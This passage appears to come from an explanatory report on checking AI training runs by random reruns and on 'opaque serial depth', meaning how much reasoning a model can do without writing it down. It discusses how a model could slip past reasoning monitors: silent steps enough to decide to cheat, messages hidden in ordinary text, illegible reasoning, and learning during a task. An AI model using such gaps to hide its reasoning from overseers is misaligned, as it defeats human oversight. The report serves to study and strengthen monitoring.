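
Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, choose pieces at random. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of its checkpoints, so it can't change them after learning which pieces the inspector has chosen. If a share s of the pieces is entirely fake, the chance that k random reruns find at least one is at least

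1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 10% of a run is fake, rerunning 44 pieces gives a 99% chance of finding a fake one, whether the run has 1,000 pieces or a million. If only 1% is fake, the same chance requires rerunning 459. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only on networks with at most 500,000 weights, which are tiny by current standards.

Choi and colleagues' full protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It prevents one kind of cheating by fixing the order of the data before training, which is impossible when the model generates its own data. In principle, a company could save every attempt together with the weights that produced it. An inspector could then recompute the updates without rerunning the attempts, and could use a single pass over the saved text to calculate how likely those weights were to produce each token. Checking an eight-hour attempt might then take minutes. But the inspector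 would have to trust the saved responses from laboratories and customers, because getting them again would take as long as it did the first time.

### Reasoning that never reaches the record

A complete record of a run is much less useful if the agent didn't write down its important reasoning. A transformer's design limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. During one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so reasoning that needs more sequential steps than one pass provides has to go through text. Opaque serial depth measures how long the reasoning can get before it has to go through text.

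In the paper that introduced the measure, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 sequential steps for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the text that the larger model reads adds only 20 steps to its limit. If that model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do nearly 12 million steps in sequence, but at most 11,662 of them between one readable token and the next.

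Sheffield and colleagues use a slightly different way of counting. They approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of each layer and S the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. They found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

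Recurrent designs, which pass a model's internal state from one step to the next without turning it into words, could increase serial depth far more. The table shows the approximate effect on a model that starts with the depth of the largest Gemma 3.

| Design | Longest unreadable chain of steps |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 11,662 |
| Looped transformer that repeats all its layers four times per token | about 47,000 |
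| Latent reasoning that feeds the internal state back 1,000 times | about 12 million |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one task to the next | No limit set by the model's size |

Keiblinger's proposed network for long tasks would have the same drawback, because its LSTM carries an internal state across up to 100,000 screens. An agent might become better at tracking a long project but harder for its overseers to follow.

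Recurrent models differ in serial depth. Mamba and DeltaNet models usually process text one token at a time, but a computer can get the same result with a much shorter chain of steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count them as only moderately deeper than standard transformers.

People also disagree about what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma repeatedly revises a whole block of text and passes internal states between revisions. By Sheffield and colleagues' definition, this makes the model very deep. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, although later models of this kind might not.

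Serial depth may already affect how well leading models can be monitored. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be one cause, but the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Low opaque depth makes readable reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Thousands of silent steps may be enough for a model to make a simple decision to cheat. A model could also hide a message in ordinary-looking text, or training could make its reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues count illegible text as readable if the model first learned to write from human text, because this rule lets a company calculate the depth before training.

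The theorems behind the argument are also weaker than they may seem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that one of them applies only to texts longer than H^(2^(4L)) tokens, where L is the number of layers and H measures how much information the model can pass along. Even with one layer and an H of 1,000, that is 10⁴⁸ tokens. The practical case for monitoring therefore depends more on experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models that needed written reasoning to do well struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

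Letting an agent learn during a task could weaken that protection. Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates during a task towards opaque depth, since the new weights can carry information from one step to the next in a form that nobody can read. They don't count ordinary training, because it happens outside the model's work on a task. An agent that learned during a six-month project might need fewer separate training runs, but overseers could explain less of what it did from its written record.
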